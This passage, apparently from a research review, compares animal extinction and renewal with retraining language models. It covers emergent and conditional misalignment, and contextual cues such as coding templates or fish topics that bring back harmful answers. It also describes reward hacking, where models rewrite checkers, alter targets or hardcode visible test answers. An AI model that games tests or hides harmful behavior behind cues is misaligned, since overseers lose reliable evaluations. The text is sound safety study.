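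Neither experiment trained the network to avoid what it had learned earlier, as a penalty does. The relearning times in the artificial grammar suggest that deep suppression could cancel savings of 14 or 18 percent.

### Facts that return during further training

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term spurious forgetting for a loss of performance that doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps.

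They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old people and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of the test questions correctly if the retraining came within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96 percent if it came at the end. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts. Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

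In the same article, ten examples designed to make a chat model completely obedient reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100 percent to zero, and ten examples of refusals then brought it back to about 99 percent. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because the experiment did not include a model without safety training for comparison.

The transformer that Palit and colleagues trained recovered old facts without even this kind of retraining. The old facts had answers from one half of the answer set, and the new facts had answers from the other half. At its lowest point, the transformer recalled only 12 percent of the old facts, but for 86 percent of them it still ranked the correct answer first within the old facts' half. Its errors came mostly from ranking the new facts' answers too high, not from confusing the old facts with one another.

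In their explanation, the shared push toward the new answers enlarges a part of the network's internal state that is common to all facts. The rescaling step gives every state the same total length, so enlarging the common part shrinks the part specific to each fact. If the two parts are at right angles and the common part is s times as long as the specific part, the specific part's length is 1/√(1 + s²) of the total. This fraction falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0.32 at s = 3.

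The shared push is fast. In a simplified model with 128 new facts, it reaches every fact, old or new, with a weight of 0.5, while the correction specific to one new fact reaches that fact with a weight of only 1/128. What happens next depends on the sign of

a − sb

where

- a is how much the common direction still helps to pick out the new facts' correct answers;
- b is how strongly the specific parts of the new facts favor their correct answers, and it is negative while they favor wrong ones.

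The common part grows while this quantity is positive and shrinks while it is negative. At first b is negative, so a larger common part helps by suppressing wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, b is positive and the common part interferes with correct answers. If a is close to zero by then, training shrinks the common part. The old facts share the common part, so they reappear as it shrinks.

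The old facts stay hidden if a remains large. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the two terms balance at s = 2, and the common part never goes away. Palit and colleagues think this kept the old facts hidden in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts were about the makers of real products, since the kind of product is a clue to its maker. New facts about invented people gave no such clue, because their employers were random. The table shows the percentage of old facts that the model recalled after fine-tuning, down from 87 percent before. The last column shows recall after the experimenters removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix.

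| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Recalled after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. When the edited model recalled 66 percent of the facts about products, it recalled 79 percent of the old facts, compared with 72 percent for the unedited model at the same stage of learning.

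Recovery was never complete, for several reasons. The force that reduces the common part fades as the network makes fewer errors on the new facts. The final layer stores some of the preference for the new answers and never reverses it. Small changes specific to each old fact also accumulate during training. In the simplified model, replay protected against the temporary loss much better than against the lasting one. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised recall of the others from 17 to 50 percent at the lowest point, but only from 54 to 62 percent at the end.

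Palit and colleagues expect such recovery to be weaker with real data. They tested only one pretrained model, and the products differed from the invented people in more than the clue to the answer. Recalling where an old person worked does not conflict with anything in the new training, so that fact can return without hurting the network's performance. With a penalized shortcut, however, suppression continues to improve the reward as long as the penalty applies, much as the common direction continued to help with real products. This kind of recovery is therefore more likely for habits that a penalty suppressed by accident than for the one it targeted.

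### Recovery through training and recovery through time

Spontaneous recovery in animals looks similar, but it happens while a rat sits in its home cage, whereas the network recovered only because its training continued. The timing also followed the network's progress in training. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but by then the network had always learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts. Its performance on the old facts later declined again, whereas fear in Quirk's rats kept increasing over two weeks.

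The contrast may be less sharp than it seems, because rats keep learning when an experiment pauses. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that training a network on new associations usually improves its recall of old, unrelated ones that it remembers imperfectly. They called this spontaneous recovery, attributed it to the very large number of weights in a network rather than to any particular design, and suggested that it might be relevant to memory in the brain. If it contributes to recovery in rats, those that learn an unrelated task during the break should recover more than those that do not.

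*Free-Lunch Learning* examines a related effect: people who relearn some words of a forgotten language seem to regain others too. The paper proves that networks that spread each association over many connections must show this effect, and that it becomes more likely as the number of connections grows. The biographies that returned after retraining on other people are an example in a language model. By the same reasoning, a little accidental reward for one version of a shortcut might revive other versions that did not receive that reward.

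Recovery can even follow a schedule. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 100 news articles in a fixed order, five times over. In the second round, a model with a billion weights got worse at predicting the first article until it reached about the sixtieth, then started to improve. By the time it returned to the first article, it had regained more than half of what it had lost in that round. This did not happen when the order changed from round to round, and the effect was much weaker in the smallest model. Yang and colleagues found signs that the models had come to represent neighboring articles more similarly, so training on one also helped with the next. The recovery resembles a hummingbird's return to a flower that is about to refill, but it can happen without a sense of time if the order of training is regular.

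## Language models corrected with good chat data

A language model that learns a harmful habit in one kind of task can then behave harmfully in many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not behave this way. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means in conflict with human values.

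Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect as insecure code by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it reduced harmful answers in the fine-tuned models.

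Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate a villain, and therefore to lie and give bad advice as well. If they are right, training on good conversations about any subject, even ones without code, might make the model less likely to imitate a villain.

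### Code first, chat second

A developer who finds such a model might simply train it further on good conversations. Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with the three stages of ABA renewal:

- **Training in A.** GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, trained on the insecure code.
- **Correction in B.** Separate copies then trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good chat examples. The requests came from a public collection released by the company Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.
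- **Test.** Each copy answered eight open questions 100 times, for instance how to make a quick buck. It did so once with no further instructions and once with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The system prompt told it to fill in a template and write its answer as a string of text in the programming language Python.

GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The experimenters excluded incoherent answers and answers that consisted of code.

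The match with the animal experiments is imperfect. The test questions were not programming tasks, so only the form of the prompt resembled context A. Also, the model had originally learned to write insecure code, but the good chat examples corrected a different response. A comparable rat would have learned to press one lever in room A, started pressing another in room B as a side effect, and then gone through extinction with only the second lever. The graders discarded code, so the test did not measure whether the corrected models still wrote insecure programs.

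### A return at 0.41 percent

More good data meant fewer misaligned answers. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost none on ordinary prompts, and it scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

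These percentages represent very few answers. Three training runs, eight questions and 100 repetitions make 2,400 answers, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers, compared with one on ordinary prompts (fewer if the graders discarded many). If these eleven answers were independent, chance would rarely split them so unevenly. But answers from the same training run are not independent, and in one model that Dubiński and colleagues examined closely, two of the eight questions accounted for the effect. The tenfold ratio is also unreliable because the smaller count is a single answer.

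The correction was also very effective on code-like prompts. The size of the reduction depends on the rate of misaligned answers before correction, and two results give a rough estimate of that rate. In the original experiments, 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on ordinary prompts and 65 percent on prompts that resembled the coding data. A model trained on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent good chat gave 25 percent misaligned answers with the same coding prompt. With either 65 or 25 percent as the starting rate, the correction removed more than 98 percent of the misaligned answers.

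It is less clear whether this is renewal. The coding prompt made misaligned answers more likely even before the correction, so a higher rate afterwards does not show that the correction depended on context. To count as renewal, the correction would have to work less well on code-like prompts than on ordinary ones. One way to compare its effect on the two is by the odds of a misaligned answer, which are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one. A 20 percent chance, for example, means odds of 0.25.

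| Prompts and source of the earlier rate | Before correction | After 10,000 good examples | Odds fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, original experiments | 20% | About 0.04% | About 600 |
| Code-like prompts, original experiments | 65% | 0.41% | About 450 |
| Coding prompt, 90 percent insecure mixture | 25% | 0.41% | About 80 |

If 65 percent is the right starting point, the correction worked almost equally well in both contexts, and the coding prompt kept the influence it already had. If 25 percent is right, the correction carried over to code-like prompts much less well, as extinction does when a rat changes rooms. The experiment did not include a copy of the model that received its good examples under the coding prompt, which would correspond to the rats that went through extinction in A.

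Dubiński and colleagues explain the result by dividing what the model learned into a general tendency toward harmful answers and a tendency tied to features such as code templates. Good chat data reduces the first and may leave some of the second. This resembles the two-cue version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which room A keeps its strength while the animal is elsewhere. Even if the second tendency survived intact, it could produce few harmful answers once the first had become very weak.

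The same pattern appeared in other models. After 10,000 good examples, a copy of GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers on ordinary prompts but still gave some with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this remainder "substantial", but they also use that word for GPT-4o's small remainder, so this one may be small too. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, still gave misaligned answers to the coding prompt after about 43,000 good examples. Replacing the good data with examples based on Alpaca, another public dataset, did not remove the effect either.

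### Correction from another subject

Correction had looked easy in tests that used only ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

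*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) extends this finding to three smaller open models, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The researchers trained each model on one kind of data to make it misaligned, then on another to correct it, using twelve kinds of each for Qwen. On ordinary prompts, misalignment was low after most corrections, regardless of how closely the subject of the good data matched that of the bad.

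The one difference Wang and colleagues found was that the model was more likely to write insecure code after correction with health advice than after correction with secure code. They suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the harm, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. Checking whether the model still writes insecure code is therefore a better test of whether the original learning survives than asking it about ruling the world or making money.

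### Good and bad data together

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a single mixture of insecure code and good chat examples. This resembles teaching a rat that pressing a lever brings a reward in one room but not in another, with sessions in both rooms throughout. It is not an ABA design, because no correction follows the harmful training.

On ordinary prompts the mixtures looked safe. Even with 90 percent insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1. The coding prompt gave very different results:

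| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the data the model learned it from. They found it even when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code. Reducing the share of bad data from 90 to 20 percent made little difference to GPT-4o, so dilution mostly changed which prompts produced harmful answers.

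The averages also hide unexpected results for single questions. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers after training on some intermediate mixtures than after training on mixtures with more insecure code. The experimenters trained six models instead of three on several of these mixtures, and the difference remained. A developer therefore cannot assume that removing some of the bad data will reduce every kind of harmful answer.

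Training on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code led to 22.3 percent misaligned answers under the coding prompt, about 54 times the rate in the two-stage experiment, where chat data followed the code. Insecure code made up 37.5 percent of the examples in the two-stage experiment (6,000 of 16,000), so the order of training seems to have mattered more than the proportions.

A possible explanation comes from the simulated maze robots, which showed renewal only if replay kept the old rewarded experiences in their training during extinction. A mixture likewise keeps presenting insecure code alongside good chat, so training favors separating them. When the chat data comes second, the insecure code is no longer there to maintain the earlier behavior. Neither experiment made this comparison, but it fits both sets of results.

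Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code or health. When only 5 percent of the data was incorrect, the models' internal feature for morally questionable characters became noticeably more active, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment on ordinary tests. Developers could measure such a feature for signs of a problem with a mixture before anyone has guessed which cue brings out the bad behavior, but its activity alone does not show what the model will do.

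### Poisoned fish

In the coding experiments, the good and bad data differed in almost every respect. For a subtler test, Dubiński and colleagues built sets of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes were dangerous. One recipe for baked cod called for crushed leaves of oleander, a poisonous shrub. The dangerous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of each set, and the rest were safe recipes without fish.

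The experimenters then asked the usual questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a reference to the sea. They excluded answers that were themselves recipes, so a model could not score as misaligned just by repeating its training. With 20 percent dangerous recipes, GPT-4o gave these results on three of the questions:

| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Version about fish or the sea |
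|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical dinner guests | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The cue was a topic, and it worked in questions unrelated to cooking. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less, giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10 percent dangerous recipes.

### Prompts that excuse the behavior

Developers can also try to limit the damage while a model trains on harmful examples. In inoculation prompting, they give each training example an instruction that explains or permits the bad behavior. This makes the model less likely to become harmful in general, because the instruction accounts for the behavior it is learning. They remove the instruction before releasing the model.

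A prompt that excuses a behavior during training can become a cue for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When trained without an excusing prompt, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time if a question had the same unusual format as the 90 answers. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction. When the instruction was present, the model did so nearly every time.

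The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought Hitler back at a substantial rate, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. For a second excusing prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only the prompt itself and close paraphrases worked as cues, and removing a single descriptive word stopped the effect. It is therefore hard to predict from a cue's wording how widely it will generalize.

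Gautam and Shah confirmed the basic effect in three open models they had trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. When they restored the excusing prompt, between 28.9 and 40.4 percent of answers were misaligned. They then collected about 200 answers that each model gave without the prompt and trained the model to give the same answers with it. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero. It also fell under paraphrases of the prompt and under related prompts that never mentioned the harmful trait.

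Training on the same number of general instruction examples, without the excusing prompt, helped only partly. This comparison comes close to providing the control group that the two-stage experiment lacked, because it compares correction with the cue to correction without it. The two sets of examples also differed in subject and in who wrote the answers, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. The result still favors correcting a behavior in the context where it might return.

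### What a model treats as a context

The obvious context for a rat is the room, but for the language models it could be the format of an answer, a topic, the wording of an instruction or even a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on a mixture of good chat and bad security advice, a request to explain things for a complete beginner was enough to bring out the harmful behavior. None of these cues is a request for harm, but all of them are connected with the harmful examples, much as the color of a small screen controlled extinction in pigeons better than their position in the arena did.

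A cue can also bring back the suppressed behavior without matching the training data exactly. The boredom question was not in GPT-4o's recipe training data, and a fishing trip is only loosely related to a recipe for cod. This generalization makes the behavior easier to find by accident, but it also makes it harder to list every risky prompt. The researchers in these experiments knew which data was harmful and could design prompts to match. A developer who doesn't know that a data set contains harmful examples has little reason to try questions about fishing.

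Models also differ in the cues they learn. In one experiment, models trained on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes showed almost no misalignment on ordinary prompts. When the test questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.3 percent. A prompt that reveals a hidden behavior in one model may therefore fail to reveal it in another trained on the same data.

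### Replications and objections

Emergent misalignment is less common than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure or insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. The measured rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions after seeing them bring out interesting behavior, and the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on those questions but 6 percent on 48 preregistered ones. The 0.41 percent that remained after correction might also be lower on a broader set.

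Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping before that point kept an average of 93 percent of the task learning. But when they used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while an early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a copy trained on secure code.

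*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) more directly questions how fast correction works. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round did restore the misalignment.

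The apparent immunity had depended on a superficial difference between the two sets of answers. The same problem could affect the experiment with code and chat, because its good and bad data differed in length, subject and format. The correction might have partly taught the model a new style of answer, in which case the coding prompt would bring back some of the old style along with the harm. Repeating the experiment with good and bad answers of similar length and form would show how much of the return depends on style.

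### Good examples are not a penalty

The good chat examples raised the probability of other answers without penalizing harmful ones, so in the terms of the animal experiments they taught a replacement response. Reinforcement learning can penalize harmful answers that the model itself produces, which could suppress a habit more narrowly or more broadly than good examples do. Dubiński and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, but Wang and colleagues showed that it can cause emergent misalignment when a grader rewards wrong answers.

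The experiments also measured only answers, which don't establish that a model has a goal. A model that talks about ruling the world may be imitating a character without pursuing anything beyond the conversation. The harmful answers had never earned a reward or appeared in the training data. They were a side effect of learning to write insecure code, whereas training directly strengthened a penalized proxy before the penalty began. A proxy with a long history of reward might resist correction better than such a side effect.

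The training was also small and artificial, with a few thousand examples that the experimenters had deliberately made harmful. Dubiński and colleagues call it a toy setting, but point out that real training sets combine material from many sources, and that some of it may be harmful without anyone noticing. The mixing experiments are more relevant to that situation than the experiment with code followed by chat, and they produced much higher rates of misalignment.

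In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, while most of these models learned from answers written by another model. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of this difference using excusing prompts. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the excusing prompt brought out misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 learned from insecure code for teaching purposes, using its own answers reduced the rate from 8 percent to zero. Qwen3-32B showed almost no such benefit on the trivia task, so training a model on its own answers does not reliably prevent it from associating harmful behavior with a cue.

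## Penalties on reward hacking during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the grader penalizes a response that the model has already produced by lowering its score. The penalty does not show the model what to write instead, as good chat examples do for harmful answers. Its effect therefore depends on what the model happens to try during training and on the prompts where it tries it.

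### How a penalty changes a policy

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible responses to each prompt. The maze robots learned the value of each move and mostly took the best one, whereas policy-gradient training changes the probabilities directly. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times and a grader scores each answer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write the central quantity, the advantage, as

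Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and r̄ is the average reward for all the answers in the group. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a correct program earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. A program that hacks the tests also earns 1, unless a checker catches it and subtracts 0.75.

| Eight answers to one prompt | Penalty | Average reward | Advantage of a hack |
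|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 2 hacks, 2 failed | None | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 correct, 2 hacks, 2 failed | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.31 |
| 0 correct, 2 hacks, 6 failed | 0.75 | 0.06 | +0.19 |
| 8 hacks | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

When some answers are correct, the penalty turns the advantage of hacking from positive to negative. If the task is too hard for the model, a hack still earns more reward than a failed answer, so training strengthens hacking despite the penalty. If all eight answers are hacks, the penalty lowers each answer's reward and the average by the same amount, so it has no effect.

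Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, derives that the penalty for an ideal agent must exceed the difference between the best reward available by breaking the rules and the best reward available within them. In the example that difference is zero, so any penalty would be enough for an agent that could always find the correct program, but a weaker agent may need a larger one.

The pressure also changes as the behavior becomes rarer. If the model hacks with probability p, a penalty of size c costs it c × p on average. The log-odds of hacking are z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The penalty therefore pushes the log-odds down with a force of c × p(1 − p). This is 0.25c when the model hacks half the time, about 0.05c at 5 percent and only 0.0025c at a quarter of a percent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement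 Learning*, obtain the same factor for agents that learn to pursue objects. (The original version of GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes the force fade more slowly.)

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to reply to patients in counseling conversations, using a reward model, a network that imitates psychologists' preferences. A second language model looked for verbal habits that the reward model seemed to favor wrongly and wrote 20 penalties for them. The rarer habits disappeared within a few training steps. The most common ones became much less frequent but persisted at low rates until the end of training.

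The system dropped a penalty once no sampled answer triggered it, although the reward model's preference for the habit had not changed. When Baldo and colleagues later retrained the reward model on about 15,000 comparisons that marked these habits down, its score again kept rising while the quality of the replies fell. Mostly different habits caused the new decline, so correcting particular responses had not stopped the model from finding others that the reward model scored highly.

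A penalty also works only if training includes situations where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the real goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an agent that should go to a piece of cheese but can learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. If the cheese is rarely anywhere else during training, going to the corner earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese, and a penalty for going to an empty corner would hardly ever apply.

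### A toy example with two contexts

The following toy example, with invented numbers, shows how a penalty in one context might affect behavior in another. The log-odds of a behavior are the sum of a shared weight, which applies in every context, and a context weight, which applies in only one. Each update changes both by the same amount, and all weights start at 0.

| Stage | Shared weight | Context A | Context B | New context |
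|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| After reward in A | 1.5 | 3 (95%) | 1.5 (82%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| After a penalty in B | −0.75 | 0.75 (68%) | −3 (5%) | −0.75 (32%) |
| After a heavier penalty in B | −2.25 | −0.75 (32%) | −6 (0.2%) | −2.25 (10%) |

Reward in A raises the log-odds of the behavior there to 3, half through the shared weight and half through A's own weight, so the log-odds in B start at 1.5. The penalty in B has to lower them by 4.5 to reach −3, again half through the shared weight and half through B's own weight. A's own weight stays at 1.5. The agent therefore misbehaves 5 percent of the time in B but 68 percent of the time back in A. In a new context the rate is 32 percent, well above the rate in B but below the initial 50 percent.

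In the two-cue conditioning example, extinction stopped once the room's negative strength had canceled the tone's remaining positive strength. A penalty on log-odds instead keeps lowering them, but more and more slowly. By the p(1 − p) rule, moving the log-odds in B from −3 to −6 takes about 12 times as much penalized training as moving them from 1.5 to −3. A developer who watched only B would see the rate fall from 5 to 0.2 percent and might think the additional training pointless, even though it would cut the rate in A from 68 to 32 percent.

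The result depends heavily on the equal split between the two weights. If the shared weight took 80 percent of every update, a penalty that reached −3 in B would leave the behavior at 21 percent in A, compared with 91 percent if it took 20 percent. The split also determines how far the original learning spreads, so in this model a habit that generalizes widely is also easy to suppress widely. In rats, however, the first learning carries over to a new room much better than extinction does. To reproduce this, the model's shared weight would need to take a smaller share of penalty updates than of reward updates.

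Brown and Young tested a more elaborate model of this kind on real agents, inspired partly by learning theory in the tradition of Rescorla. They trained 298 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, many of them on one target and then on another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Agents kept some of their preference for features of the first target, even when the second target did not share them. In the model, training on one target changes the value of another feature only to the extent that the network treats the two as similar, so the value of a dissimilar feature barely changes. When the two targets shared a feature, agents learned less about the second target's new feature, much as Kamin's rats learned little about a second signal.

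The model predicted the preferences well with 57 adjustable parameters. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the results provide little evidence about whether later learning depends more on context than earlier learning does. Brown and Young also replaced one rewarded goal with another, without penalizing the first.

### A penalty that reduced hacking on other tasks

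*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that suppression can spread. Its task is an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it returns edited copies of both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the checker so that any answer passes. Because arithmetic is easy to verify, the experimenters always knew whether it had cheated.

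Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task. They then took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six that had not learned to hack, and fine-tuned it on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which happened to be hacks. Reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate above 96 percent.

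The experimenters penalized hacks using a detector that compared the returned files with the originals and caught any tampering. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0 and a hack earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than a failure. All three penalties still kept hacking below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model also kept improving at the real puzzles, so hacks increasingly competed with honest solutions, which earned a higher reward.

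Khalifa and colleagues then tested the trained models on two sets of ordinary programming problems not used in training. They used another language model to identify hacks and calculated the hack rate as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On HumanEval, the rate was 0.38 without a penalty and 0.15 with the largest penalty. On LeetCode problems, the rates were 0.14 and 0.03.

The model also hacked these problems differently. In the number game it had almost always rewritten the checker, but on HumanEval it mostly wrote programs that returned the answers to the visible tests. The penalty for tampering with files therefore reduced a response that the detector had never penalized. Nobody would have expected this from the animal results, because inhibition in rats was specific to one response.

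However, the penalty applied from the first step of reinforcement learning, so it kept a small tendency from growing into a strong habit rather than suppressing a habit that had already formed. A weaker habit would also spread less to other tasks, even if the penalty had no effect outside the number game. The remaining rate of 0.15 on HumanEval was still five times the model's rate of 0.03 before any of this training.

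In another condition, the experimenters told the model during training that the checker could be rewritten, and it hacked nearly every time. When they removed that statement for the test, hacking almost vanished, although nothing had ever penalized it. A low rate of hacking on ordinary prompts can therefore mean that the behavior depends on a particular prompt, as in conditional misalignment.

### When honest solutions are scarce

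Hacking can also fade and return without any penalty. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests but did it badly and earned little reward. They then mostly wrote honest solutions for about 15 steps. These also earned little because the problems were hard for the models, which went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The same sequence appeared in five runs of each model.

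Wu and Tang tested whether scarce reward caused the return by limiting how many correct solutions could count in each step. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking came back. On easier problems, one of the two models never resumed hacking. This looks like resurgence in rats, which return to an old lever when pressing its replacement is no longer rewarded. But the models came back with a better hack than the one they had given up, so finding a method that worked explains part of the rise in hacking.

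Wu and Tang also reduced the reward for answers when the model's internal activity resembled a general pattern for taking shortcuts. With this penalty in place from the start, the hacking rate at the end of training was 24.9 percent instead of 99.9 in one model and 15.1 percent instead of 78.9 in the other. Copies that could not rewrite the tests during training did so only 2.5 and 1.9 percent of the time when given the chance, so the penalized models had still learned much of the habit. *hacktrace* (2026) reports a larger reduction with a penalty based on a monitor's score, which cut hacks among the passing solutions of Qwen3-14B from 95.9 to 4.0 percent.

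### Hacking under a prompt that forbids it

These experiments varied the task, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, varied only the system prompt, which makes their results easier to compare with those of experiments that move rats between rooms. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a flawed grader that accepted a test function written by the model itself. Throughout training, the system prompt gave the model the role of a programmer. The table gives the percentage of responses that hacked the grader under each of four system prompts.

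| System prompt in the test | Ordinary training | With the regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, as in training | 49.8 | 0.2 |
| None | 41.8 | 0 |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7 | 0 |
| Prompt that forbids hacking | 53.6 | 0 |

The untrained model never hacked under any of the prompts. After ordinary training, hacking rates varied by 6 to 9 points between runs, so the differences between prompts mean little. An explicit prohibition made no visible difference.

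This matches the wide generalization of first learning in animals. In the toy example, equal rates everywhere would mean that the whole update had gone to the shared weight, so a penalty should spread as widely as the habit did. Extinction in rats spreads less widely than first learning. Zhao and colleagues did not penalize the habit after it had formed, so their results don't show how widely a penalty would spread.

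In one study, researchers fine-tuned 120 models on four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different prompts. A habit spread less beyond its training prompt if that prompt had put the model in an internal state far from its default one. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers' explanation is that a chat model has a default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, which also influences its answers under other instructions. A penalty might follow the same pattern and spread best from a plain prompt, though this is only an extrapolation from how habits are learned.

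While the model learned to program under the programmer prompt, it also answered with no system prompt, and the regularizer in the table penalized it for departing from its original behavior in those answers. The regularizer measured this departure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. An answer whose probability rises from 0.1 to 50 percent contributes ln(500), or 6.2, while one that rises from 20 to 50 percent contributes 0.9. The regularizer therefore puts the largest penalty on responses that the original model almost never gave, such as a newly discovered hack, and it doesn't require a hack detector.

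The penalty applied only without a system prompt, yet hacking disappeared under the programmer prompt as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen a hack only after the model has tried it, and that discouraging the hack in one context makes the model less likely to discover it in the others. This would be good evidence that restraint can spread between prompts, but it concerns a habit that never formed.

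The same method had a very different result when used with supervised fine-tuning on examples that contained hacks. Qwen3-4B still hacked 74 percent of the time under the training prompt, while its rate under other prompts fell from about 70 to 11 percent. The model learned to hack mostly under the training prompt, much as models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data learn to behave harmfully only in some contexts.

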